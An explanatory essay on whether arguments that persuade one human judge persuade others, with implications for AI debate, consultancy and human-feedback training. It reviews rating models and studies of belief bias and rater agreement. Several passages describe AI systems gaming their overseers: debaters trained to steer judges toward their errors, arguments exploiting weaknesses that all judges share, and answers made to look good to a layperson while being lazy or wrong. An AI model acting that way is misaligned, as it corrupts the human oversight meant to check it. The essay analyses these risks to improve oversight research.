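# Does an argument that convinces one human judge convince the others?

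## What it means for an argument to convince more than one judge

Several methods for supervising AI systems rely on a judge, a person who reads or hears arguments and decides which of two debating systems argued better or which of two answers is preferable. Developers use these verdicts to train or check the system. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that present-day oversight "bottoms out in human judgement". Because a few judges stand in for many users, the value of their verdicts depends heavily on transfer, the degree to which an argument that convinces one judge also convinces others.

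In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of factual questions before human judges. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, which is the true answer, or dealt only with exploratory research. Carro and colleagues describe a judge who at first believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed, but who accepted after reading the debate that there was a market to restrict, so the debater with the true answer won.

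Suppose a second person reads the same transcript. Someone who remembers Concorde, the supersonic airliner, will give the same verdict, but from memory rather than because of the transcript. Someone who distrusts official accounts of aviation history may read it and not change their mind. An experimenter cannot tell from the first judge's verdict alone which of these reactions is typical.

### Methods that rest on one person's verdict

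Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. In the version proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) in *AI safety via debate*, both systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a human who has seen the whole exchange names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system trains to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can show where this holds. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. Most people who receive its answers will therefore never have judged a debate, and the training judges' verdicts stand in for theirs.

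In consultancy, a single AI system with no opponent argues for one answer, which may be wrong, while the judge questions it and then decides. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, and Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a simulation of human feedback training, in which developers train an AI system on people's preferences between its outputs. Experimenters who find that judges do better with debate than with consultancy want the result to hold for people outside the experiment, which again assumes that judges respond to arguments in broadly similar ways.

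Training on human feedback presumes that what convinces the raters would also convince other people. This is easy to overlook because the raters' preferences directly shape the behaviour of a product that other people use. In *Writeup*, an account of their 2019 work on debate at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the arrangement to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers, and which errors are rewarded depends on which layperson judges them.

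Paying people to judge outputs is expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to predict which output people will prefer, and use its predictions in place of human judgments during training. Irving and colleagues proposed doing the same for debate, and checking the reward model by showing the same debate to it and to a human and comparing their judgments. This check doesn't specify which human to use. A reward model trained on many raters gives each text a single score, which may match none of the raters' judgments when they disagree. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) counts reward models among the proxies that can fail to capture what people want. Disagreement among those people is one way this can happen.

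An argument can convince one judge and fail with another even when the debater isn't manipulative. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two sides arguing over whether the judge should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side answers that expedited service takes two weeks. That reply should work on any judge who lacks a passport. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a version in which the Alaska side objects that Bali is too hot, and the Bali side answers that this judge prefers too hot to too cold. That is a good argument, but it fails with a judge who hates heat. Its success with the first judge is an example of judge-specific persuasiveness, the part of an argument's success that depends on who is judging and does not carry over to other judges.

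### Agreement, ranking and changes of mind

People who ask whether a winning argument would win over others can mean three different things.

Someone who asks this question may want to know how often two judges give the same verdict on the same argument or pair of arguments (item-level agreement). They may want to know whether two judges who each assess many arguments would rank them alike. Or they may want to know whether an argument that changed one person's opinion would change someone else's in the same way.

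The answers can differ widely. If two judges each accept nine arguments in ten but choose independently which to reject, they still agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although they have no common view of which arguments are good. Two other judges might rank a hundred arguments in the same order and still disagree on many verdicts because one has a lower standard for acceptance. The reader who remembers Concorde agrees with the judge in the supersonic case without having changed any opinion.

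Which sense matters depends on the use. A debate with one judge ends in a single choice, so item-level agreement matters most. A reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons, and judges' individual quirks can partly cancel out, so similarity of ranking matters more.

### A model of a rating

A simple statistical model keeps these things apart. Suppose judges score arguments on a numerical scale. Then

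rating = overall mean + argument strength + judge leniency + (argument × judge) + noise

or, in symbols, for the *r*-th time that judge *j* rates argument *a*:

$$y_{ajr} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_j + \gamma_{aj} + \varepsilon_{ajr}$$

The overall mean μ is the average rating over all judges and arguments. Argument strength α is how far an argument's average rating across all judges is above or below μ. Leniency β is how generously a judge scores in general. The combination term γ (called an interaction in statistics) measures judge-specific persuasiveness, which is how much better or worse an argument does with a particular judge than strength and leniency together predict. Noise ε is the variation that would occur if the same judge rated the same argument again, due to factors such as tiredness or a careless reading.

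Only α is common to all judges. Judges who resemble each other, in politics for instance, may have similar values of γ, in which case an argument can carry over within their group and stop at its edge. Leniency has no effect on rankings. When one judge compares arguments *a* and *b*, the difference between the two ratings is

$$(\alpha_a - \alpha_b) + (\gamma_{aj} - \gamma_{bj}) + \text{noise}$$

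and both μ and β have dropped out.

The table holds invented ratings, out of ten, of three arguments by four judges.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Argument B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Argument C | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In this crossed design, every judge assesses every argument, so the row and column averages are comparable. If each judge had rated a different argument, no one could tell whether a high rating came from a strong argument or a generous judge.

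Judges 2 and 3 differ by exactly one point on every argument, so they differ only in leniency and rank the arguments identically. Judge 4 ranks them in the reverse order. Adding A's strength (+1) and Judge 4's leniency (−1) to the overall mean of 5 predicts a rating of 5 for A, but Judge 4 gave it 3, two points lower. Judge 4 rated C two points higher than predicted. In a debate between A and C, Judges 1, 2 and 3 would choose A, but an experimenter who recruited only Judge 4 would report a win for C.

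If a rating of 5 or more counts as acceptance, Judge 1 accepts all three arguments and Judge 3 accepts only A. They agree on one argument in three, even though they rank the arguments in the same order. Judges 3 and 4 also agree on one in three, since both reject B, but they rank the arguments in opposite orders. A researcher who looked only at item-level agreement would see no difference between the two pairs.

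The model also gives a measure of transfer. If noise and judge-specific appeal are unrelated from one judge to the next, the expected correlation between two judges' ratings, over many arguments, is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

where each σ² is the variance of one part. In the table, the covariance between two judges' ratings averages 0.5 over the six possible pairs, which estimates the numerator. The variance of a single judge's ratings averages 2.5, which estimates the denominator. So ρ is 0.2. (Three arguments and four judges are far too few for a real estimate, and the method counts Judge 1's habit of using a narrower range of scores as an interaction, although it changes no ranking.) With a ρ of 0.2, an argument that scores two points above one judge's usual level should, on average, score only 0.4 points above another's.

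Averages over many judges correlate much more strongly than individual judges' ratings do. If two separate groups of fifty judges rate the same set of arguments, averaging within each group cuts the variance from idiosyncrasies and noise to a fiftieth. The correlation then rises from 0.2 between individuals to 0.5 / (0.5 + 2/50), or about 0.93, between the group averages, even though the judges' tastes are unchanged. A high correlation between group averages is therefore weak evidence that one judge's ratings can substitute for another's.

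We can't tell from the table whether Judge 4 dislikes argument A or misread it, because with one rating per cell, the interaction γ can't be separated from the noise ε. Repeated ratings make this possible. Two ratings of the same argument by the same judge differ only by noise, so half the average squared difference between them estimates the noise variance. Subtracting that from the combined variance of γ and ε gives an estimate of the interaction variance. If Judge 4 rated A again a month later, another 3 would make taste the more likely explanation, while a 6 would point to noise. In practice, judges remember their earlier scores, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

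Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes a related distinction between a human judge's random and systematic errors. He treats a judge as having a range of possible answers to each question, since the same person may answer differently on different occasions. Asking the same question often enough removes the randomness but not the systematic errors, so the procedure has to reach the truth through different questions. The rating model divides systematic errors further into those peculiar to one judge, which other judges can correct, and shared weaknesses, which most judges have. In the model, an argument that exploits a shared weakness counts as strong and transfers very well between judges.

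Irving's post also warns that humans may be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer them towards that fraction. This warning applies to any estimate of ρ, because variance shares depend on the arguments used to estimate them. A debater trained against one judge gains from anything that raises that judge's rating, whether through α or γ, so a ρ estimated on ordinary arguments may be too high for the arguments that debater makes.

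### Why a change of mind is harder to study than a rating

Carro and colleagues measured directly how a debate changed judges' answers. Each judge chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and did both again. The difference between the two answers is harder to analyze than an ordinary rating, which a rater can repeat on the same text a month later. A judge can meet an argument for the first time only once, so repeated measurement can't separate that judge's particular susceptibility to it from chance.

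The crossed design also has a problem. Hearing argument A on a question changes how a judge responds to argument B, so the effect of B depends on the order. Carro and colleagues therefore gave each participant only one debate, to keep it from influencing the judgement of another. But this makes it impossible to tell from a single participant's result whether the debate was persuasive, the person was easy to persuade, or the two happened to be a good match.

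A judge who is already fully confident in the right answer cannot move towards it, so a good argument would look ineffective in a sample full of such judges. Carro and colleagues therefore arranged for about half their judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, likewise recruited some judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and others with sceptical ones.

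Even then, people sometimes change their answers between two askings for reasons unrelated to what they read in between. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing them with a randomly chosen group that did not see the message. The difference between the groups' average opinion changes is the treatment effect. Random assignment makes this average trustworthy, but an average effect of two points on a hundred-point scale could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in five moved by ten and the rest did not move. Comparing the effect in different kinds of people narrows down the possibilities, but it can't show how much the message moved any one judge.

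### Where the question came from

Irving and colleagues raised the problem in the 2018 paper, in a section on whether people believe whatever they want to hear. They were concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how well it fits prior beliefs instead of by its logic. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the honest debater may have no way to win. The first remedy they list is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. They also suggest giving more weight to people who judge better, and training people to improve.

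Irving and Askell turned the worry into a research programme and asked social scientists to carry it out. They proposed that humans play the debaters, because language models of the time could not hold a serious debate. They wrote mainly about aligning an AI system with one individual's values, because this is already hard enough, but added that aligning one with a group's values matters too. Their seven questions about judges include whether good judges can be told from bad ones, perhaps by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, and whether teams judge better than individuals.

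Their informal trials already involved second judges. In one debate, on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. For the next debate they let the judge interrupt with questions, then showed the finished transcript to several other people, mainly to check that facial expressions in the room had not given the liar away. The two precautions conflict somewhat, because the judge's questions steer the debate toward clearing up that judge's confusions, and later readers may have others.

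Barnes and colleagues at first planned to collect many verdicts on each transcript from paid online workers, which would have produced early data on whether an argument that convinces one judge convinces others. They dropped the plan, partly because the workers rushed and partly because the debates failed too often even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. They then aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, within ten minutes, on physics puzzles such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Meeting this target would also have limited disagreement between judges, because on questions with two possible answers, two judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time can differ at most 20 per cent of the time.

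The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since taken up the programme. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from its alignment team, makes "good human input" one of the conditions for debate to work. AISI's research agenda on human error, *Cognitive Science*, credits Irving and Askell and lists ways in which people introduce systematic error into training, including idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and cognitive biases. In the rating model, idiosyncratic priors fall under γ, lapses of attention mostly under noise, and biases that nearly everyone has under α. Another question in the agenda is whether pooling several raters' answers, or weighting them by confidence, would improve the result.

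For these problems, AISI assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in principle, so if two judges disagree, at least one is wrong. This assumption fits physics puzzles better than questions about holidays. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (a 2026 workshop proposal led from the institute), note that values vary greatly between individuals and cultures, and ask what human feedback signals measure. On a question of value, a large γ may accurately reflect what one person cares about, and averaging it away would discard information that a system serving that person needs.

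## Studies in which many people rate the same arguments

In a fully crossed design, every person rates every argument. Few people will rate that many, so researchers usually have each person rate a handful, with enough people rating each argument to separate its general quality from the leanings of its readers.

### Prior belief and the quality of evidence

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) reported three experiments of this kind in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. Participants first rated how far they believed each of eight political claims, on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then read one argument about each claim and judged its quality on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Half the arguments supported the claim and half opposed it.

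Americans disagree sharply about all eight claims. Four lean left: that human activity is primarily responsible for climate change, that abortion should be legal, that kneeling during the national anthem is an appropriate form of protest, and that private prisons are not well run. The other four lean right: that the United States should continue fracking, that "three strikes" laws are an appropriate punishment for reoffenders, that further gun control laws are unnecessary, and that cancel culture is bad for society.

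The good arguments summarised evidence, mostly from ProCon.org, a non-partisan website that sets out both sides of political questions. One, on gun control, included the statistic that the American gun homicide rate was 25 times the average of comparable rich countries. The bad arguments restated the claim in other words, or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the main experiments, the researchers had 49 people compare good and bad versions side by side to check that readers could see the difference.

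Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings more. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the effect of belief in the first experiment was about three times the effect of quality. Stating a belief first might have suggested that beliefs ought to count, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were the same.

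The third experiment addressed another possibility, that one side's arguments were simply better written. Deans-Browne and Singmann composed deliberately inconsistent arguments, which offered a point for the conclusion, then a point against it, then another point for it. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. Since the two texts hardly differed, most of the gap in ratings must come from the match between argument and judge, the interaction γ in the rating model.

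Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, give detailed figures for a replication with 152 people. (They put the ratio in the original experiment at about two and a half.) Each participant rated four good arguments, two inconsistent ones and two appeals to authority. One appeal to authority defended legal abortion mainly by reporting that Joe Biden, then president, supported it. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Each step up the belief scale raised the rating of a supporting argument by 0.30 points and lowered the rating of an opposing one by 0.35. The scale spans six steps, so at an average of 0.325 points per step, belief could shift a rating by 1.95 points.

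Belief therefore had the larger maximum effect, by about a third. But that maximum compares the most convinced believer with the most convinced disbeliever, and most pairs of judges are closer together. Two readers' beliefs must differ by about 4.5 steps (1.45 / 0.325) before that difference affects their ratings more than the difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority does. For good and inconsistent arguments, the figure is 2.4 steps. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, repeated the comparison of good and inconsistent arguments with 112 people. They found a quality effect of 0.68 and a belief effect of 0.20 per step, which gives a figure of 3.4 steps.

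Belief weighs more heavily on a debate judge, who compares arguments for opposite sides. Each step towards believing the claim raises one argument and lowers the other, so the gap between them moves by 0.65 points. Take a good argument for a claim and an appeal to authority against it, and assume that a neutral judge would notice only the difference in quality. If *b* is the judge's belief, running from −3 to +3, the expected gap is

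$$\text{gap} = 1.45 + 0.65\,b$$

This reaches zero at about −2.2. A judge who thinks the claim extremely false would, on average, rate the worse argument half a point higher. When the weaker argument is inconsistent, 0.79 replaces 1.45 and the reversal comes at −1.2, so judges at the two lowest points of the scale would prefer the weaker argument. This calculation is an extrapolation, because each participant read only one argument per claim and never compared two.

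Believers and disbelievers marked down the flawed arguments by about the same amount, and Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues found no interaction between belief and type of argument. So two people who disagree about abortion should still tend to agree on which of two arguments for legal abortion is better. The lack of an interaction may depend on the method of analysis. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) sorted ratings into two classes instead of treating them as a scale, and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad.

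Participants may not have been making a mistake. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point to a Bayesian account of argument, in which a reasonable person's prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems. But they had told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is a narrower question. They suspected that readers who agree with an argument recall other evidence for it and give the argument credit for that too. If so, those readers should also falsely remember reading supporting statements that were not in the text. A surprise memory test did not consistently show this pattern, so the cause is still uncertain.

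The effect also appears outside the United States. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 840 British adults, who rated arguments about immigrants as stronger when the arguments matched their own attitudes towards immigrants.

*The Moral Debater* (2022) reports more agreement among people on the same political side, based on a small study in which six people ranked arguments by effectiveness. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.29 among all six, 0.35 among the liberals and 0.51 among the conservatives. W runs from 0 to 1, but groups of different sizes can't be compared directly because W averages 1/*m* when *m* people rank at random. Converting W to the average correlation between two people's rankings, (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), corrects for this. If there were three people on each side, the correlations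 are 0.15 for the whole group, 0.03 for the liberals and 0.27 for the conservatives. On that assumption, the liberals barely agreed with each other, and the study's only evidence of greater agreement within a political side comes from three conservatives.

### Low agreement, stable ranking

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger rating study. The researchers staged 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems. The AI systems were three language models from 2024 and 2025, each set up in three ways. One set-up was the bare model. The other two split the work of composing a reply among several specialised agents, and one of these could also draw on a database of past arguments.

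The researchers then cut the transcripts into four-turn excerpts and chose six pairs of excerpts for each of the 231 possible pairings of debaters. Seven people judged each pair, saying which speaker had argued more persuasively or that the two were equal. In total, 3,234 people made 9,702 judgments. That was three each, which is enough to measure how much people disagree but too few to tell what any one person tends to favour.

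Robinson and colleagues measured item-level agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance (it has nothing to do with the α of the rating model):

$$\text{alpha} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is how often two raters of the same item disagree, and *D*ₑ is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would disagree. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raters' alpha was 0.188, so they disagreed only about 19 per cent less often than randomly paired verdicts would. In a simplified case with two equally popular answers and no ties, random pairs would agree half the time, and raters with this alpha would agree 59 per cent of the time.

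The overall ranking was far steadier. Robinson and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength θᵢ such that the probability of a rater preferring *i* to *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

They did this for all raters together and then separately by politics, age and gender. Agreement with the overall ranking of the debaters, measured with a version of alpha for ranks, was 0.990 for left-leaning raters, 0.988 for centrists and 0.922 for right-leaning raters. The lowest figure was 0.776, for the 58 raters over 70.

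These numbers overstate the agreement between groups, because each group's votes also went into the overall ranking. Left-leaning raters supplied 49 per cent of all the judgments, so their ranking was likely to be close to the overall one. Right-leaning raters supplied only 14 per cent, which makes their 0.922 more informative. The ranking's main feature, that all nine AI systems came above all 13 students, was also easy to reproduce. And because each debater's result was averaged over many excerpts, groups could agree on the ranking of debaters but still disagree about individual arguments.

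Robinson and colleagues also ranked the debaters by who won under a formal theory of persuasion dialogue, in which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. This ranking agreed only moderately with the raters' ranking (0.410). The student who ranked first on formal wins was fifteenth with the raters, and the raters' favourite, a version of GPT-4o with several agents and the database, was thirteenth on formal wins.

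The mismatch with formal wins is weak evidence that the raters were wrong, because formal wins are a doubtful measure of sound reasoning. Each AI system judged for itself whether it had conceded, so one that rarely conceded could do well without arguing well. Many pairs of debaters also never met. If formal wins were a good measure, the mismatch would suggest that raters of every political leaning share a weakness for polished prose. It does show that people of different politics can agree closely on a ranking that doesn't follow from the logic of the debates.

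### Why averages are reliable when single verdicts are not

Let *r* be the reliability of one rater, which is the correlation ρ of the rating model. Averaging over *n* raters divides the variance from idiosyncrasies and noise by *n*, so the reliability of the average is

$$R_n = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/n} = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and *Rₙ* is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of *n* people. With *r* = 0.19 it gives:

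| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Robinson and colleagues collected 42 judgments for every pair of debaters, so each debater's place in the ranking is based on 882 judgments. According to the formula, that many judgments should produce a stable ranking even if raters barely agree on any single pair.

Alpha is only a rough stand-in for *r*, because it measures agreement between choices, whereas *r* is a correlation between numerical ratings. The formula also assumes that raters depart from the general view independently of each other. If all the raters in a group share a political leaning, adding more people like them makes their average more stable without bringing it closer to the other side's average.

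A stable average also doesn't make any single verdict reliable. However many people rate the arguments, the correlation between their average rating and one new judge's ratings can't exceed √*r*, which is 0.44 when *r* is 0.19. Even a perfectly known average would account for only 19 per cent of the variation in that judge's ratings. Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of what people think in general, whether they are annotators comparing AI outputs or people reading debates.

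### How much it helps to know the judge

Computer scientists wanted programs that could recognise a convincing argument, and at first they treated disagreement between readers as error.

Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych built an influential collection of argument comparisons in 2016. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) describes how crowd workers compared 1,052 arguments from online discussions in 16,081 pairs and said which argument in each pair was more convincing. In one pair about who founded Singapore, the first argument was a sentence in capitals about Farquhar having to obey his boss, Raffles, and the second described Raffles's town plan. Two workers in the example preferred the second and one preferred the first. Habernal and Gurevych used an algorithm to merge such votes into a single label. For the strictest version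 of the data, they also dropped ties and conflicting preferences, which left 11,642 pairs, 28 per cent fewer.

A program trained on these labels learns what most readers prefer. It can't take the individual judge into account, because the labels no longer record who voted for what. Simpson and Gurevych kept some of the disagreement in their own model, but they treated it as random noise added to each argument's convincingness, which in terms of the rating model merges γ with ε.

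For *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), Lukin, Anand and colleagues gave 637 online workers a ten-item personality test and asked for their views on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. The workers then read a balanced summary, a short factual exchange from an internet forum, or a short emotional one, and stated their views again. The researchers used a program to predict whether each reader's view would shift strongly one way, strongly the other way, or not much. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

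Knowing the reader's personality raised accuracy most for emotional exchanges, from 53 to 56 per cent. It added only one percentage point for balanced summaries (57 to 58) and factual exchanges (49 to 50). The gain for emotional exchanges was larger on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, which rose from 0.44 to 0.56. But a ten-item personality test is a crude measure, so these small gains don't show that persuasiveness depends little on the judge.

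A judge's convictions seem to be more useful than their personality for predicting which arguments will convince them. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) assembled data from debate.org, where users debated each other and other users voted. They found that the voters' religious and political ideology played a more important role than the debaters' language.

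A later study of the same website, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), examined 833 political debates in which voters had said whether the "pro" side, the "con" side or neither made the more convincing arguments. A single vote matched the majority 60.7 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. The language model GPT-4, given only the debate transcripts, matched the majority about as often, at 60.5 per cent.

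Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, tried to separate an argument's general appeal from its appeal to part of the audience. They borrowed a model that political scientists use to place legislators on a left–right line from their votes. In their version, the probability that argument *a* wins over judge *j* is

$$P = \sigma(\theta_j \phi_a - d_a)$$

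where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The judge's position is θ, and φ is the argument's polarity, or how strongly it attracts one end of the line and repels the other. The last term, *d*, is how hard the argument is for anyone to accept, so a low value means broad popularity. The researchers estimated each judge's position purely from past votes, and liberals and conservatives still came out clearly apart.

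On about 60,000 votes from debate.org, the best version predicted 62.6 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without the popularity term, accuracy fell to 60.4 per cent. Kornilova and colleagues don't report accuracy without the polarity term, so the contributions of popularity and polarity can't be compared directly. But the debaters' declared positions on issues such as abortion predicted 61.1 per cent of votes, compared with 58.1 per cent for the words of their arguments. The features that made an argument popular were also mostly different from those that made it polarizing. Popularity was associated with style and measured quality, while polarity was associated with positions on political issues. This fits Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments, in which better evidence helped with all readers but the conclusion divided them by belief.

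More recent programs try to predict each annotator's labels separately. Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, used two collections with five annotators each, who had labelled how concrete an argument was, whether a conclusion followed from its premise, and whether the conclusion added anything new. They compared a program trained only on majority labels with several that knew which annotator they were predicting. The best of these resembled film recommendation systems, which learn from people with similar tastes. It raised the average F1 score (out of 100) from 53.8 to 57.8 for concreteness, from 47.6 to 66.0 for validity and from 43.5 to 62.0 for novelty.

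The best program predicted nearly the same label for every annotator, so most of its advantage must have come from learning their common standard better, not from knowing the individual judge. Individual votes make this possible because they hold more information than a majority label. For example, one text consisted only of the German for "bike lane blocked by cars". Two annotators called it highly concrete, two moderately concrete and one vague, but the best program predicted "moderately concrete" for all five. A version with a separate text-reading component for each annotator got four of the five right, but over whole test sets it scored about the same as the best program on concreteness and lower on the other two tasks. Programs that learned from each annotator in isolation did worse than the majority program on two of the three tasks, partly because some annotators had labelled very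 few examples.

*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs could predict where people would disagree about an argument. Annotators named the human values behind each argument, such as personal security or achievement. Some programs predicted each annotator's answer and reported a disagreement whenever the predictions differed. Their F1 scores were between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Programs trained directly to recognise contested arguments scored between 0.65 and 0.80. The task concerned the motives behind arguments, not their strength, but the result suggests that it can be possible to predict that judges will disagree about an argument without being able to predict which of them will object to it.

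### Calling an argument strong and being moved by it

Most of these studies asked people to assess arguments, which doesn't show whether the arguments changed their minds. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's task, the highest ratings for a supporting argument tend to come from people who already hold the belief most firmly, and who therefore have the least room to become more convinced. Someone who holds the opposite view may give the same argument a middling rating and still become less sure of that view.

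In a preliminary study by Lukin and colleagues, workers rated the strength of arguments, and the researchers used those ratings to decide how to represent prior beliefs and personality in their programs. Only the main study, which used a separate group of people, measured changes of view. People with extreme views changed less than people nearer the middle, and balanced summaries changed views more than forum exchanges did. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, so some of the change may have happened because the researchers asked people for their views twice.

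People's willingness to act on evidence can also differ from how they rate it. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes an experiment in which participants read about two poorly conducted studies, one recommending exercise while learning and the other recommending a tidy classroom for exams. For each recommendation, people who rated the evidence higher were more willing to follow the advice. But participants were more willing overall to adopt the tidy classroom, even though they rated its evidence lower and noticed more of the flaws in that study.

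## Randomised experiments that compare how different groups respond to one message

In a randomised persuasion experiment, nobody has to say how good an argument is. Researchers compare the opinions of people who saw a message with those of a randomly chosen control group, which gives the treatment effect. To find out whether a message affects Democrats and Republicans equally, researchers calculate the effect within each party and subtract:

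$$\Delta = (\bar{y}_{D,\text{message}} - \bar{y}_{D,\text{control}}) - (\bar{y}_{R,\text{message}} - \bar{y}_{R,\text{control}})$$

Each party's starting point drops out. Democrats may like a candidate far more than Republicans do, and Δ can still be zero.

Comparing groups takes many more people than measuring an average. If half the sample belongs to each party, the estimated difference in effect between the parties (Δ) has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many participants. "No significant difference" in a modest sample is therefore weak evidence that two groups respond alike. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* (2026) describes a survey experiment on health justice with 944 Democrats and 421 Republicans. Democrats rated the policies as more important than Republicans did, and the messages' effects did not differ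 significantly by party, but a sample of that size could miss a moderate difference.

### One experiment, repeated through a campaign

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck avoided this problem in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) by repeating the same experiment during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 people in each of 29 weeks. In most weeks, participants watched one of two current campaign advertisements, both of them, or an advertisement for car insurance. They then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. Over eight months, the researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 participants.

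The average advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.049 points in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Democrats' ratings moved 0.035 points further than Republicans', but the standard error was just as large, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. The effect did not clearly depend on whether an advertisement attacked or praised its target, whether a candidate or an outside group paid for it, or whether the viewer lived in a closely contested state.

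Estimates from single weekly experiments were much more extreme, ranging from nearly −0.5 to more than +0.5 points, mostly because of sampling error. Four were statistically significant. If journals had published only those four, readers would have seen one advertisement that worked very well and three that backfired, and might have invented theories to explain the difference.

The evidence that groups respond equally is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Coppock and colleagues ran four tests of whether all the true effects could be identical. Three gave no firm reason to reject this, but the fourth, on candidate ratings split by viewers' party and type of state, rejected it decisively (p = 0.0002). On that measure, they estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.15 points. This is small on a five-point scale, as they say, but three times the average effect. If the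 effects followed a bell curve, more than a third of them would be in the opposite direction from what the advertiser intended.

For vote intention, the estimated spread of effects was two percentage points whether or not the researchers split the results by group. For candidate ratings, splitting the results roughly doubled the spread, from 0.07 to 0.15. Only the ratings results, then, suggest that an advertisement's effect depends a good deal on who is watching.

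Some of this dependence followed party lines. Pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats by 0.106 points, while pro-Republican ones moved them by −0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero. Republicans responded about equally to both kinds (0.039 and 0.048). Coppock and colleagues point out that they did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, any of which might divide viewers in ways that party does not.

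### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, both sides generally move towards it by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains. The book draws on a series of randomised survey experiments and argues that backfire, in which people respond to unwelcome evidence by moving the other way, is very rare.

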